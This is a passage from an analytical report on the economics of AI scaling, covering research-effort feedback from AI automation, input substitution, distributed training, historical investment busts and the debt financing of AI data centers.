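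Effective compute might not keep growing 4.5-fold a year if investment stopped growing, because better algorithms also depend on growing investment in researchers and experiments. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort has been tripling each year, as fast as algorithmic efficiency. On that assumption, a 1% increase in effort has gone with a 1% improvement in algorithms. For chips, a 1% increase in effort went with about 5% more transistors.

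AI would therefore slow much sooner than chips if effort stopped growing. Under the model used for the last row of the doubling-time table, algorithmic efficiency would improve 4.3-fold in three years with constant effort, compared with 27-fold if effort kept tripling. With constant effort, the rate of improvement would halve within a year. The exact numbers are unreliable because the model assumes that doubling effort doubles the rate of discovery, and the estimates behind it cover only a few years. But the difference from chips is large enough that AI probably depends more on growing effort.

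### Can AI supply the missing effort?

AI systems could do more of the research, which would let effort keep growing even when companies can't hire fast enough. The companies' own measurements suggest this has begun. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in which Anthropic's staff said AI had made them about four times as productive. The amount of code each Anthropic engineer added per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a comparison of research decisions, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models.

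OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. At that rate, a researcher would spend about $150,000 over 250 working days. This spending is good evidence that researchers find the agents useful, but it is an input to research and doesn't measure the output.

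Self-reported productivity is also unreliable. In a 2025 randomized trial by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, though those tools are long out of date. METR's 2026 survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4x to 2x, well below Anthropic's figure, although not all respondents were AI researchers.

Tests of research ability give mixed results. In a study with more than 100 language researchers, Chenglei Si and colleagues found that AI-generated research ideas were rated higher than human ones. Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra let AI systems attempt four research projects on their own and found weaknesses in how they chose ideas and carried them out. The companies' latest models often beat people at well-defined optimization problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but fail most of the complex debugging tasks.

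Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong the feedback must be for AI progress to keep accelerating without more staff or computing power. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score on the Capabilities Index. If each point raises research effort by about 15%, seven points roughly triple it, which is enough to produce the next tripling of efficiency at least as quickly. A stronger effect would make each tripling faster than the last.

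One estimate of AI's actual effect on research productivity compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. It assumes that AI had no effect on researchers' productivity at the time of the first model and had quadrupled it by the time of the second. Productivity would then rise 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ is about 4), so seven points would raise research effort only 1.9-fold. The gains reported in METR's survey imply just 2% to 4% per point.

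Below the threshold, feedback from AI research could still make the slowdown much milder, though it would not prevent it. At 9% per point, the frozen-effort calculation above gives a 7.7-fold improvement in algorithms over three years instead of 4.3-fold.

The conclusion that feedback is too weak depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate of tenfold a year but don't use it in their calculation. With the same growth in effort, that rate would lower the threshold to about 7% per point, which Anthropic's reported gains would exceed. Those gains are probably too high, partly because quicker programming doesn't speed up every part of research. But a 16-point average could hide a much stronger effect in the latest models. In a METR (2026) note, two of the paper's authors call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid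 and extended acceleration.

Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that progress will stay closer to linear, because adding agents leads to more repeated and wasted work. AI may also improve some parts of development much more than others. If two necessary processes each use half the compute and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them to almost nothing, overall efficiency only doubles, and further gains must come from the other process.

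*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) is more optimistic about the strength of the feedback, because better AI could also improve hardware and generate income for more research. In the paper's simple simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. But the simulation assumes full automation of software research, and current systems still need people for much of that work.

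### Rising cost per step as a warning sign

Cost per unit of progress is a poor warning sign because it rises in so many healthy technologies.

| Rising cost | What followed |
|---|---|
| Transistor counts, from 1971 | Kept doubling about every two years for four decades |
| New drugs, from 1950 | Approvals held up, and efficiency improved slightly after 2010 |
| Crop yields, from the 1960s | Yields kept rising |
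| US nuclear reactors, from the late 1960s | Orders collapsed in the 1970s |

Only the reactors stalled within about a decade, partly because of rising costs. Chip progress has since slowed, but anyone who predicted a stall in the 1970s because effort was rising would have been wrong for decades.

Bloom and colleagues also found falling research productivity in more than 85% of the companies they studied. If 10% of trends stall and a sign this common appears before every stall, seeing it raises the chance of a stall only to about 12%.

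It is more informative to compare the growth in effort with the growth in its funding. Chipmakers dropped out when their sales could not support the cost of the next generation. Because a plant takes years to plan and build, this comparison could have given a few years' notice. It would also have wrongly flagged companies that later gained customers from the ones that left.

Anthropic's figures currently point away from a stall. Its spending on computing for training, research and internal use rose nearly fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but fell from about 103% of revenue to 36% because revenue grew exceptionally fast. If revenue growth slowed to twofold a year while this spending kept growing fivefold, the spending would exceed revenue again in a little over a year.

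## Replacing a scarce input with another

A company that is short of one input can sometimes use more of another. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily it can do this. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers and companies respond by using 2% more computing per researcher, the elasticity is 2. Economists call two inputs substitutes if their elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At zero, companies need the two in fixed proportions.

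The standard formula is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

output = [a × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K and L are the amounts of the two inputs, a is the weight of the first, and σ is the elasticity. The formula raises each input to a power, takes a weighted average, then raises the result to the reciprocal of that power. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^a × L^(1−a).

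Suppose both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight, and K rises tenfold while L stays fixed. At an elasticity of 0.5 the power is −1, so output is 1/(½ × 1/10 + ½), or about 1.8. The last three columns of the table show how fast output grows if K instead rises fivefold every year.

| Elasticity | Output after K rises tenfold | Growth in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 1.7x | 1.15x | 1.03x |
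| 1 | 3.2x | 2.2x | 2.2x | 2.2x |
| 2 | 4.3x | 2.6x | 3.4x | 4.1x |

If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, output can never more than double, however much K grows, so a single shortage stops growth within a few years. At an elasticity of 1, the shortage causes a lasting slowdown, and at 2 growth mostly recovers. The elasticity also tends to rise over the years, because users need time to redesign products and build plants.

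### Five material shortages

| Shortage | Price | Time to replace | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charcoal for British iron, 1600s | Rose over decades | Over a century | Coke replaced it after about 1750 |
| Chilean nitrate in Germany, 1914 | Almost none for sale at any price | 1 to 3 years | Synthetic nitrate supplied the army, but farms went short |
| Natural rubber in the US, 1942 | Capped by the government | 2 to 3 years | Synthetic output passed 700,000 tons in 1944 |
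| Cobalt, 1978 | About $7 to $25 a pound, higher on the spot market | 1 to 4 years | Users switched, and prices fell back |
| Rare earths, 2010 | Roughly tenfold for several metals | 1 to 2 years to use less, over a decade for new supply | Prices fell, but dependence on China remained |

Germany developed a substitute for Chilean nitrate shortly before the First World War cut off its supply. Chile supplied more than half of the world's nitrogen for fertilizer and explosives, and in 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned that its deposits would run short within decades. Fritz Haber made ammonia from nitrogen in the air in 1909, and Carl Bosch's team at the chemical company BASF opened the first plant in 1913. When the British blockade began a year later, BASF already had a working process, which it would not have had ten years earlier. It still had to enlarge production and add a step that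 turned ammonia into nitric acid.

The US lost about 90% of its rubber supply when Japan occupied Southeast Asia. Chemists already knew how to make a usable synthetic rubber, and the government paid for about 50 plants, so construction didn't have to wait for high prices to justify it. Heavy truck tires still needed some natural rubber.

In 1978 rebels invaded the mining region of Zaire, which produced about half of the world's cobalt. Output hardly fell, but buyers panicked. Magnet makers switched to ferrite magnets, which were already on the market. Jet engine makers took longer because they had to test new alloys.

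China mined about 97% of the world's rare earths in 2010, when it cut its export quotas and temporarily stopped shipments to Japan. Users soon found ways to need less of them, but new suppliers struggled. The American company Molycorp restarted a mine in California, then went bankrupt in 2015 after prices collapsed. When China restricted exports again in 2025, some carmakers had to halt production.

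British ironmakers had wanted to replace charcoal with coal since at least the early 1600s, but sulfur in the coal made the iron brittle. In 1709, Abraham Darby succeeded with coke, a purified form of coal. Most ironmakers waited another 40 years to switch because coke iron cost more than charcoal iron.

Replacement was quick where the alternative already worked, producers could make enough of it within two or three years, and someone kept paying for it. A price spike is enough to make users cut back, but a new mine or plant needs high prices or government support for much longer.

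An input's share of spending can help show whether a replacement is working. If the input's relative price doubles, spending on it relative to the other input rises 41% when the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, but halves when it is 2. The expected jump in memory's share of cloud companies' capex suggests these companies have no good substitute for memory yet. But the spending shares of both cobalt and rare earths rose without a stall following, so a rising share is weak evidence of a coming stall until it has lasted several years.

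### More computing per task instead of larger training runs

On-site power can replace a grid connection, and synthetic data can replace some human text. Developers can also make up for a smaller training run by using more compute on each query, for example by letting the model reason for longer or try several answers.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2023 Epoch AI study that implies a rate at which extra computing per task can replace computing used in training. One point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is equivalent to about 16% to 35% more computing per task, and a training run ten times larger adds about 15 points. Matching that gain without the larger run would therefore take roughly 9 to 90 times as much computing on every task.

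Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much people use the model. Suppose a developer trains a smaller model for $100 million instead of a larger one for $1 billion, saving $900 million. If the smaller model needs nine times as much computing per task, the developer saves money overall only if serving the larger model would have cost less than about $110 million over its lifetime. If it needs 90 times as much, the limit is about $10 million. The exchange therefore suits a few valuable tasks, such as research, much better than a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

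However, Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that used nine times as much computing would cost no more than today's version after about a year and a half, and one that used 90 times as much would do so after just over three years.

The exchange rate is uncertain because it combines two studies of different tasks and model generations, and the older one predates today's reasoning models. More attempts by a smaller model may also be a poor replacement for a more capable one, since they won't help if the smaller model can't do the task at all. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to standard models of research because they imply that enough first-year computer science students could outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first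 GPT models.

### Better algorithms instead of more hardware

Estimates of how fast better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of AI performance range from 1.1-fold to 60-fold a year. Tadepalli compares several of the lower estimates, including one from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Higher estimates come from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (as cited by Cunningham and colleagues), and *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

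| What the estimate covers | Gain per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Training improvements that work equally well at any scale, 2012–2023 | 1.1x | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* |
| Training of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7x | Tadepalli |
| Computing to run open models at a fixed score on a science test | 3.2x | Tadepalli |
| Training compute for a given capability | 6x, or 9x by another method | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* |
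| All of model development | 10x | Epoch AI |
| Training compute needed to match existing models | 60x | MIRI |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in model scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that a decade of improvements reduced the compute needed to match a tiny model trained with 1e15 FLOP by a factor of only about 7.9. At 1.3e22 FLOP, near the frontier in 2023, it estimates a factor of about 3,360. Tadepalli puts the paper's total at 6,930. The switch from an older network design to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounts for a factor of 352 at the larger scale, because the transformer's advantage grows with compute.

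Catching up with an existing model is also much easier than building a better one. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the compute needed for modest capabilities fell by up to 8,000-fold over the period it covers. At the frontier, training compute grew almost 5,000-fold, while algorithms shared across the industry improved efficiency only 7.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute supplied about four-fifths of the combined gain from the two.

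Missing data widen the range further. MIRI tracks the smallest training run that reaches each capability level, then averages the trends with subjective weights. In comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, its author acknowledges that the estimate excludes proprietary models whose compute is unknown, but expects this omission to make the estimate too low. For some capability levels, the same data give estimates of only 16-fold to 26-fold a year. The ninefold estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also has a wide range, from 3-fold to 40-fold.

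None of these estimates directly shows how quickly AI would progress if hardware stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until compute catches up. But developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more chips each year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have a stronger reason to look for methods that suit the chips they have. This argument seems plausible, but nobody has tested it at the frontier.

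The uncertainty matters for longer forecasts. Tadepalli simulated whether AI could keep accelerating its own development if computing power and the number of researchers stayed fixed. It did in 49% of all simulations, but in 0% of the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains and 85% of the fifth with the fastest. These percentages reflect the assumed inputs, so they aren't forecasts.

### One training run across many sites

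If no single site can get enough power, developers can split a training run across several. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt design with 23 sites in the eastern US, connected by 4,800 kilometers of fiber-optic cable. Each site would be near a gas plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of usually idle capacity. In about 100 days, the system could complete a training run of 5e28 FLOP, 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

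The sites would split each batch of data and share their results after every step, as chips within one data center do. The run would have about 1.8 million steps of almost five seconds each. Sharing the results would take 0.22 seconds per step, including only 0.024 seconds for the signal to travel. Even if all computing stopped during each exchange, the run would take at most five days longer.

| Item | Cost |
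|---|---|
| Fiber and installation | $290 million |
| Network switches | $120 million |
| Data center construction | $90 billion |
| Server racks | $150 billion |

The network would add less than 1% to construction costs, so the expense is unlikely to stop anyone from building it. The design also assumes that each batch could contain 1.1 billion tokens, which is less certain because DeepSeek's V3 model used at most 63 million. With batches that small, each step would take only about 0.27 seconds of computing, so another 0.22 seconds of sharing data over the network could almost double the length of the run. This estimate is pessimistic because larger datasets allow larger batches, but the design depends on extrapolating that relationship a long way.

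Companies have already tried distributed training on a smaller scale. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested training between two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Epoch AI still expects developers to prefer large single sites, because a long network adds points of failure and needs permits in several states. But the distributed design would be fairly resistant to local opposition, because if one county refused its data center, the developer could build the other 22 and lose about 4% of the capacity.

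### Computing instead of researchers

AI companies might make up for a shortage of chips by adding researchers, human or AI, who could design better experiments or learn more from small ones. But some ideas may need testing at close to full scale, and extra researchers would then have to wait for chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution from 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They compared research computing per employee with the price of computing relative to wages and found an elasticity of 2.58, which makes computing and researchers strong substitutes.

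They then measured computing by the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models. The estimated elasticity of substitution fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which makes research labor and computing complements. If AI increased research labor tenfold while computing stayed fixed, the CES formula with equal weights gives 4.6 times as much research output on the first estimate and no increase on the second, taken as zero. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) instead assumes an elasticity of 1, which would give 3.2 times as much.

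The two estimates conflict because computing became much cheaper relative to wages, while the largest models grew so quickly that an experiment at their scale became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing over the same period. That is consistent with computing being a substitute for labor if its price is measured per unit of computing, but with it being a complement if the price is measured per large experiment.

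The data are too weak to decide between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute. The second estimate therefore reflects only how headcount changed with relative prices at a given level of training compute, and contains no independent evidence about experiments. Cunningham and colleagues also call the findings inconclusive. Algorithms that work best at scale have produced large gains, which small experiments could miss. This is a reason to expect researchers and research computing to be complements, at least in the short run.

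A related question is how much AI can speed up research while people must still do part of it. Tadepalli's model gives a ceiling:

maximum research output = L/(1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

L is the number of human researchers and α is the share of tasks AI can do. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61, his central value, automating half of them could raise output at most sixfold, even with unlimited AI labor. At an elasticity of zero, the limit would be twofold. His range for the elasticity is 0 to 0.83 and comes largely from models of the wider economy, so it is only a rough guide to AI research. The model also leaves out the computing that experiments need.

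### When the substitutes run short together

Several of these replacements use the same scarce equipment. Longer reasoning, synthetic data and AI systems that do research all need accelerators, so a shortage of high-bandwidth memory would limit them as well as training. Splitting a training run between sites doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs. On-site power plants need much of the same equipment as the grid, and a multi-site design needs some of that equipment at every site.

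The US had the same problem in 1942. Synthetic rubber plants and aviation fuel plants needed many of the same valves, pumps and compressors, and both used butylene, a product of oil refining. Officials had to decide which program would get these supplies first.

Replacements for a scarce input can all fail at once if they depend on the same other input. Suppose a developer has four possible replacements, each with a 30% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. Adding a 10% chance of a shortage that blocks all four raises that chance to almost 11%. Counting the available alternatives can therefore make AI scaling look much safer than it is.

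Nearly all of these substitutes require capital. A developer with plenty of money can pay for a power plant, a fiber network and extra computing per task, but a funding cut could stop all three at once. Research into better algorithms could continue on chips that companies already own, though more slowly if it depends on ever larger experiments.

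## Investment busts and what happened to the technology afterwards

Railways, telecoms and solar power all had funding cuts after similar booms. Early projects pay well, so more companies enter and borrow to build for the customers they expect. Several build for the same customers, which leaves too much capacity and pushes prices down. Then some companies default, lenders cut back on new loans and construction falls.

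A default often ruins investors without shutting down the assets they paid for. Suppose a company builds a $10 billion network with $8 billion of loans at 8% interest. The network earns $1.5 billion a year and costs $0.5 billion to run, which leaves $1 billion to cover $0.64 billion of interest. If prices fall 40%, revenue drops to $0.9 billion, and the company defaults because the remaining $0.4 billion doesn't cover the interest. But anyone who buys the network cheaply can still make $0.4 billion a year by running it.

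A third possibility is that use of the technology grows while its performance stalls, as when the owner of an old network carries more traffic every year without buying better equipment.

### British railways in the 1840s

Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway in 1843, and rising dividends were attracting investors. Over the next five years Parliament approved about 9,800 more miles, and by 1852 companies had opened a little over half that length. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) gives the yearly figures used to calculate the shares of output and the miles opened in the table.

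| Year | Railway investment | Share of GDP | Miles opened | Total miles | Revenue per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | £4.8 million | 1.0% | 105 | 2,044 | £2,202 |
| 1844 | £5.0 million | 1.0% | 104 | 2,148 | £2,328 |
| 1845 | £13.1 million | 2.4% | 293 | 2,441 | £2,499 |
| 1846 | £30.0 million | 5.2% | 595 | 3,036 | £2,470 |
| 1847 | £43.9 million | 7.3% | 909 | 3,945 | £2,129 |
| 1848 | £33.1 million | 5.7% | 1,400 | 5,345 | £1,833 |
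| 1849 | £24.8 million | 4.2% | 687 | 6,032 | £1,890 |
| 1850 | £13.1 million | 2.5% | 589 | 6,621 | £1,918 |
| 1851 | £9.9 million | 1.8% | 269 | 6,890 | £2,090 |
| 1852 | £9.7 million | 1.7% | 446 | 7,336 | £2,045 |

British railway share prices peaked in July 1845 and had fallen 64% by October 1849. Investment in the railways did not peak until 1847, and the record for miles opened came in 1848. The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned shares that had risen from £50 to £120 and then fallen to £20. Companies kept building because a half-finished line would earn nothing until it was completed.

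Official projections had promised profits of about 7% of capital. The lines then cost about 50% more to build than planned, revenue was 30% to 40% lower than projected, and running costs took half of revenue instead of 40%. Together, these errors reduce a 7% return to about 2.5%. The industry's accounts for 1850 give a similar figure. Revenue was £12.7 million, and the half left after running costs was 2.6% of the £246 million invested.

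Odlyzko argues that investors could have seen by mid-1846 that there wouldn't be enough demand. Whether they were irrational is disputed, since share prices also moved with dividends, growth and risk.

Miles of railway in service grew 21% a year from 1843 to 1848 and less than 5% a year in the 1850s. That was a severe stall, but the network never shrank. Its revenue doubled between 1850 and 1860, and revenue per mile had passed its 1845 level by 1856.

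The railway boom of the 1830s turned out better for investors. Odlyzko found in *This time is different* (2010) that it was profitable overall. Financial panics hit in 1836 and 1837, but railway investment rose until 1839, then fell by more than half by 1843. In both booms, markets ran into trouble two or three years before investment peaked. A third boom in the 1860s added about as much track as the one in the 1840s, according to Odlyzko's *The railway mania of the 1860s* (2022).

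### US telecoms from 1996 to 2003

A 1996 law opened American phone markets to more competition just as internet use was taking off. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) traces the telecom boom to such changes in regulation and technology, which made demand very hard to forecast. Capital spending on long-distance networks grew 29% a year from 1996 to 2001, or 3.6-fold in total (Noam, 2006, *Fundamental instability*).

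Much of the industry believed that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months, or growing 8-fold to 16-fold a year. Traffic did grow that fast in 1995 and 1996, but Coffman and Odlyzko (2001) found in *Growth of the Internet* that it then went back to roughly doubling each year. The last two rows of the table come from Odlyzko's later estimates.

| December | US internet backbone traffic (terabytes a month) |
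|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500 to 4,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000 to 8,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000 to 16,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000 to 35,000 |
| 2001 | 40,000 to 70,000 |
| 2002 | 80,000 to 140,000 |

A company that planned for traffic to grow eightfold a year for two years would have built 64 times its starting capacity. Traffic would have grown only fourfold in that time, leaving about 94% of the network idle. Noam reports that some carriers did leave more than 90% of their fiber unused, or "dark". Some of this spare capacity was sensible, because digging a trench costs far more than putting extra fiber in it.

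Many people also believed that users would quickly fill any new capacity. In May 1998 JANET, the British academic network, doubled the capacity of its link to the US and said in a press release that afternoon traffic was already close to the new limit. Coffman and Odlyzko checked the daily records and found that total traffic had risen by less than a third.

Circuit prices fell 50% to 70% a year from 1998 to 2003. Even with traffic doubling every year, a carrier that sold twice as much capacity at those prices would have seen its revenue stay flat at best and fall 40% a year at worst. Telecom companies worldwide had built up more than $1 trillion of debt, and WorldCom, one of the largest American carriers, went bankrupt in 2002.

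Noam finds that the telecom industry's capital investment fell by half, equipment makers collapsed and research shrank severely. Internet traffic kept growing because the fiber was still there and had become cheap to use. Progress in equipment performance suffered more. Systems that sent 40 gigabits per second on each color of light, four times the usual speed, were close to market in 2001, but carriers didn't adopt them widely until about 2007.

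Equipment makers had made the boom bigger by lending to their own customers. Treasury & Risk (2002) reported that the sales team at Lucent, then the largest equipment maker, ignored warnings that some customers might not be able to pay. Estimates of Lucent's lending commitments in 2000 range from $5.7 billion (eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires*) to $8.1 billion (a blog by the investor Tunguz), or about 17% to 24% of its annual revenue.

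When customers failed, their suppliers lost both the money they had lent them and future sales. Nortel extended $150 million of credit to NETtel, which went bankrupt that October, and by December the best bid for all of NETtel's assets was $21.4 million. According to Lazonick and March's *The Rise and Demise of Lucent Technologies*, Lucent's revenue fell from $38.3 billion in 1999 to $8.8 billion in 2006, although some of that drop came from spinning off parts of the company.

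### Solar panels after 2008

Solar manufacturers expanded quickly in the 2000s, when European subsidies made demand look secure. In 2008 Spain cut its subsidies, and new installations there almost stopped the next year. Factories, many of them new and in China, kept adding capacity, and the price of panels fell from about $4 per watt in 2008 to less than $1 in 2012. Solyndra and Q-Cells went bankrupt, as did the main unit of Suntech, once the world's largest panel maker.

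Yet annual solar installations worldwide rose from about 7 gigawatts in 2008 to nearly 40 in 2013, with only one flat year. This growth needed new spending every year, unlike the growth of traffic on existing railways and fiber. It continued because cheaper panels attracted new buyers and other governments kept subsidizing them. A fall in prices that ruins producers can therefore speed up adoption, provided someone still has the money to buy.

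After an AI bust, companies could keep running existing models for as long as the chips work, much as traffic can continue over existing fiber. Larger training runs and data centers would need new spending, as faster optical equipment did. Cheaper computing could bring in new buyers, as cheaper panels did for solar, but only a few companies could pay for the largest training runs, and they would be among the hardest hit.

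### How long AI chips last

Railway track and optical fiber can last for decades, but technology companies generally spread the cost of AI servers over five or six years. In 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its estimate from five years to five and a half.

Some chips fail early. During 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 220 interruptions from faults in the chips or their memory. At that rate, about 9% of the chips would cause an interruption each year, though many could be used again after a repair. Other chips last much longer than their accounting lifespans. A Google executive said in 2025 that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were still fully used.

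A working chip is worth running while it earns more than its electricity costs. A gigawatt of new chips earns about $11 billion a year and uses $0.75 billion of electricity, according to the figures given earlier. If new chips become 30% more cost-effective each year and rental prices fall to match, the old chips would earn about $3 billion a year after five years. Their revenue would fall to the cost of their electricity after about ten years, or between seven and eight if a glut also halved rental prices.

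Most operators would replace their chips sooner than that while power is scarce, because newer chips do more work with the same grid connection. After a bust, power would be easier to get and money would be harder to raise, so operators would probably keep old chips longer. A five-year chip life is therefore a reasonable assumption for a boom, but probably too short for a bust.

### What happens if spending halves

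Suppose spending on AI hardware has grown 70% a year and reached $100 billion. Each year's purchases last five years. The installed stock, counted at cost, is the sum of the last five years' spending:

100 + 59 + 35 + 20 + 12 = $226 billion

Spending then halves to $50 billion a year and stays there. In the first year the stock gains $50 billion and loses the oldest $12 billion, so it still grows 17%. The table continues the calculation and compares it with assets that last 30 years. The last column counts computing power instead of cost, assuming that each dollar buys 30% more every year.

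| Year after the cut | Stock at cost, 5-year life | Stock at cost, 30-year life | Computing power, 5-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +17% | +21% | +34% |
| 2 | +11% | +17% | +31% |
| 3 | +5% | +15% | +28% |
| 4 | −3% | +13% | +24% |
| 5 | −17% | +11% | +17% |
| 6 | 0% | +10% | +30% |

The stock of chips does not shrink at first because much of it is new, with 44% bought in the year before the cut. The large purchases made just before the cut wear out in years four and five, and the stock then settles at $250 billion. That is only 11% more than before the cut, while a stock of long-lived assets would have doubled over the same five years. If owners kept their chips for seven years, the stock would start to shrink in year six instead of year four.

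Total computing power keeps growing throughout, but far more slowly than the 2.2-fold a year before the cut, which would be a severe stall. The largest training runs could grow faster than total computing power for a while if developers moved chips from other work.

A data center's building, cooling and wiring can outlast several generations of chips, and they make up about 40% of the earlier cost estimate of $37 billion per gigawatt. A bust would leave them behind along with their grid connections, so the next boom could start without some of today's longest waits.

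### How Anthropic borrowed $50 billion

AI companies now rely on debt to get hardware they can't afford to buy outright. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's data centers, for example, including $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems.

A company set up for the purpose borrows from investors to buy the TPU racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the investors. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which helps design the chips, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks, and must cover most of what remains unpaid on $30 billion of the debt. Broadcom's reported maximum exposure is $29 billion.

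| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, repaid first | $6 billion | US Treasury yield plus 1 percentage point | Yes |
| A2, repaid first | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B, repaid last | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

If Anthropic defaulted with the whole debt outstanding and the racks sold for 40% of it, or $13.8 billion, all of that would go to the A1 and A2 investors. Broadcom would owe them the remaining $16.2 billion. The B investors would get nothing, because they would recover money only if the racks sold for more than $30 billion. The loss would probably be smaller, because lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, and Anthropic's payments reduce the debt.

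The difference between 8.5% and 5.75% interest on the A2 debt is $660 million a year. Broadcom's support could be saving at most that much, because A2 investors also accept a lower rate in exchange for being repaid before B investors.

Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. The cloud company Fluidstack rents them and supplies Anthropic, and Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At one site, Lake Mariner in New York State, Fluidstack's first lease lasts ten years, twice as long as Anthropic's lease on the TPUs. When the TPU lease ends, Fluidstack will still owe rent on the building, and someone will have to pay for new chips or keep using the old ones.

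### Is this telecom lending again?

Epoch AI is confident about financing partly because investors supplied $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support, which shows that some will lend against Anthropic's own prospects. Broadcom also avoids one of Lucent's problems because it doesn't have to provide the cash at the start. Outside lenders are risking their own money, so they have more reason than a sales team to check whether the customer can pay. And Anthropic has far more revenue than the young phone companies that Lucent financed.

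Campbell and Pau, journalists at The Information, describe the TPU deal as a risky way for Broadcom to increase demand for its chips, because it has smaller financial reserves than Nvidia. Broadcom's maximum exposure is about 45% of its fiscal 2025 revenue, a larger share than Lucent's commitments were of its revenue in 2000, although Broadcom's sales have grown since. PIMCO, a large bond investor, warns that demand that suppliers help finance can sustain a boom for a time but doesn't prove that customers will eventually pay. It still considers the AI boom easier to finance than the telecom boom was, because the largest buyers are financially stronger.

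The pessimistic reading is more convincing about what would happen in a bust than about whether one is near. Anthropic would be most likely to default when demand for AI was weak everywhere. Used TPUs would then sell for little, and Broadcom would have to pay lenders under its guarantee just as its own chip sales were falling. Lucent's loans failed in the same way. The guarantee therefore protects lenders well if only Anthropic gets into trouble, but less well if the whole industry does.

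The deals are also weaker evidence of easy financing than they seem. Epoch AI calls them a good test because lenders arranged much of the money before Anthropic's revenue jumped, but Broadcom (2026) announced the TPU financing, almost 70% of the total, only in June, after the jump. Suppliers also support 87% of the TPU debt.

Broadcom and its partners want to repeat the arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts of computing by the end of 2028. At about $34.5 billion per gigawatt, that would take roughly $690 billion of debt. If Broadcom backed the same share as in the first deal, its exposure could approach $580 billion, many times its annual revenue. Lenders would have to take on much more risk themselves, or other companies would have to share the guarantees.

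Supplier lending alone is a poor sign of a coming bust, since aircraft makers have financed their customers for decades. The interest rate on unguaranteed debt is more informative. If that rate rose sharply compared with the rate on guaranteed debt, or if lenders stopped buying unguaranteed debt, developers would struggle to expand beyond what their suppliers could guarantee. Chip deliveries might not fall until about a year later, because lenders would still be releasing money they had already promised.

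## The gap between AI revenue and capital spending

Lenders and shareholders will keep paying for data centers only while they expect AI revenue to repay them. The ratio of a year's AI revenue to the same year's capex, which analysts often use, is a poor guide in a boom because that year's chips will earn most of their revenue in later years. A fairer test is required revenue, the amount the equipment must earn in each year of its life to give investors a chosen return. Another measure, capex divided by operating cash flow, compares spending with the cash from all of a company's operations rather than with AI revenue. When this ratio is above 100%, free cash flow is negative.

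### How much revenue the spending needs

required revenue = capex × (1/life + return) / margin

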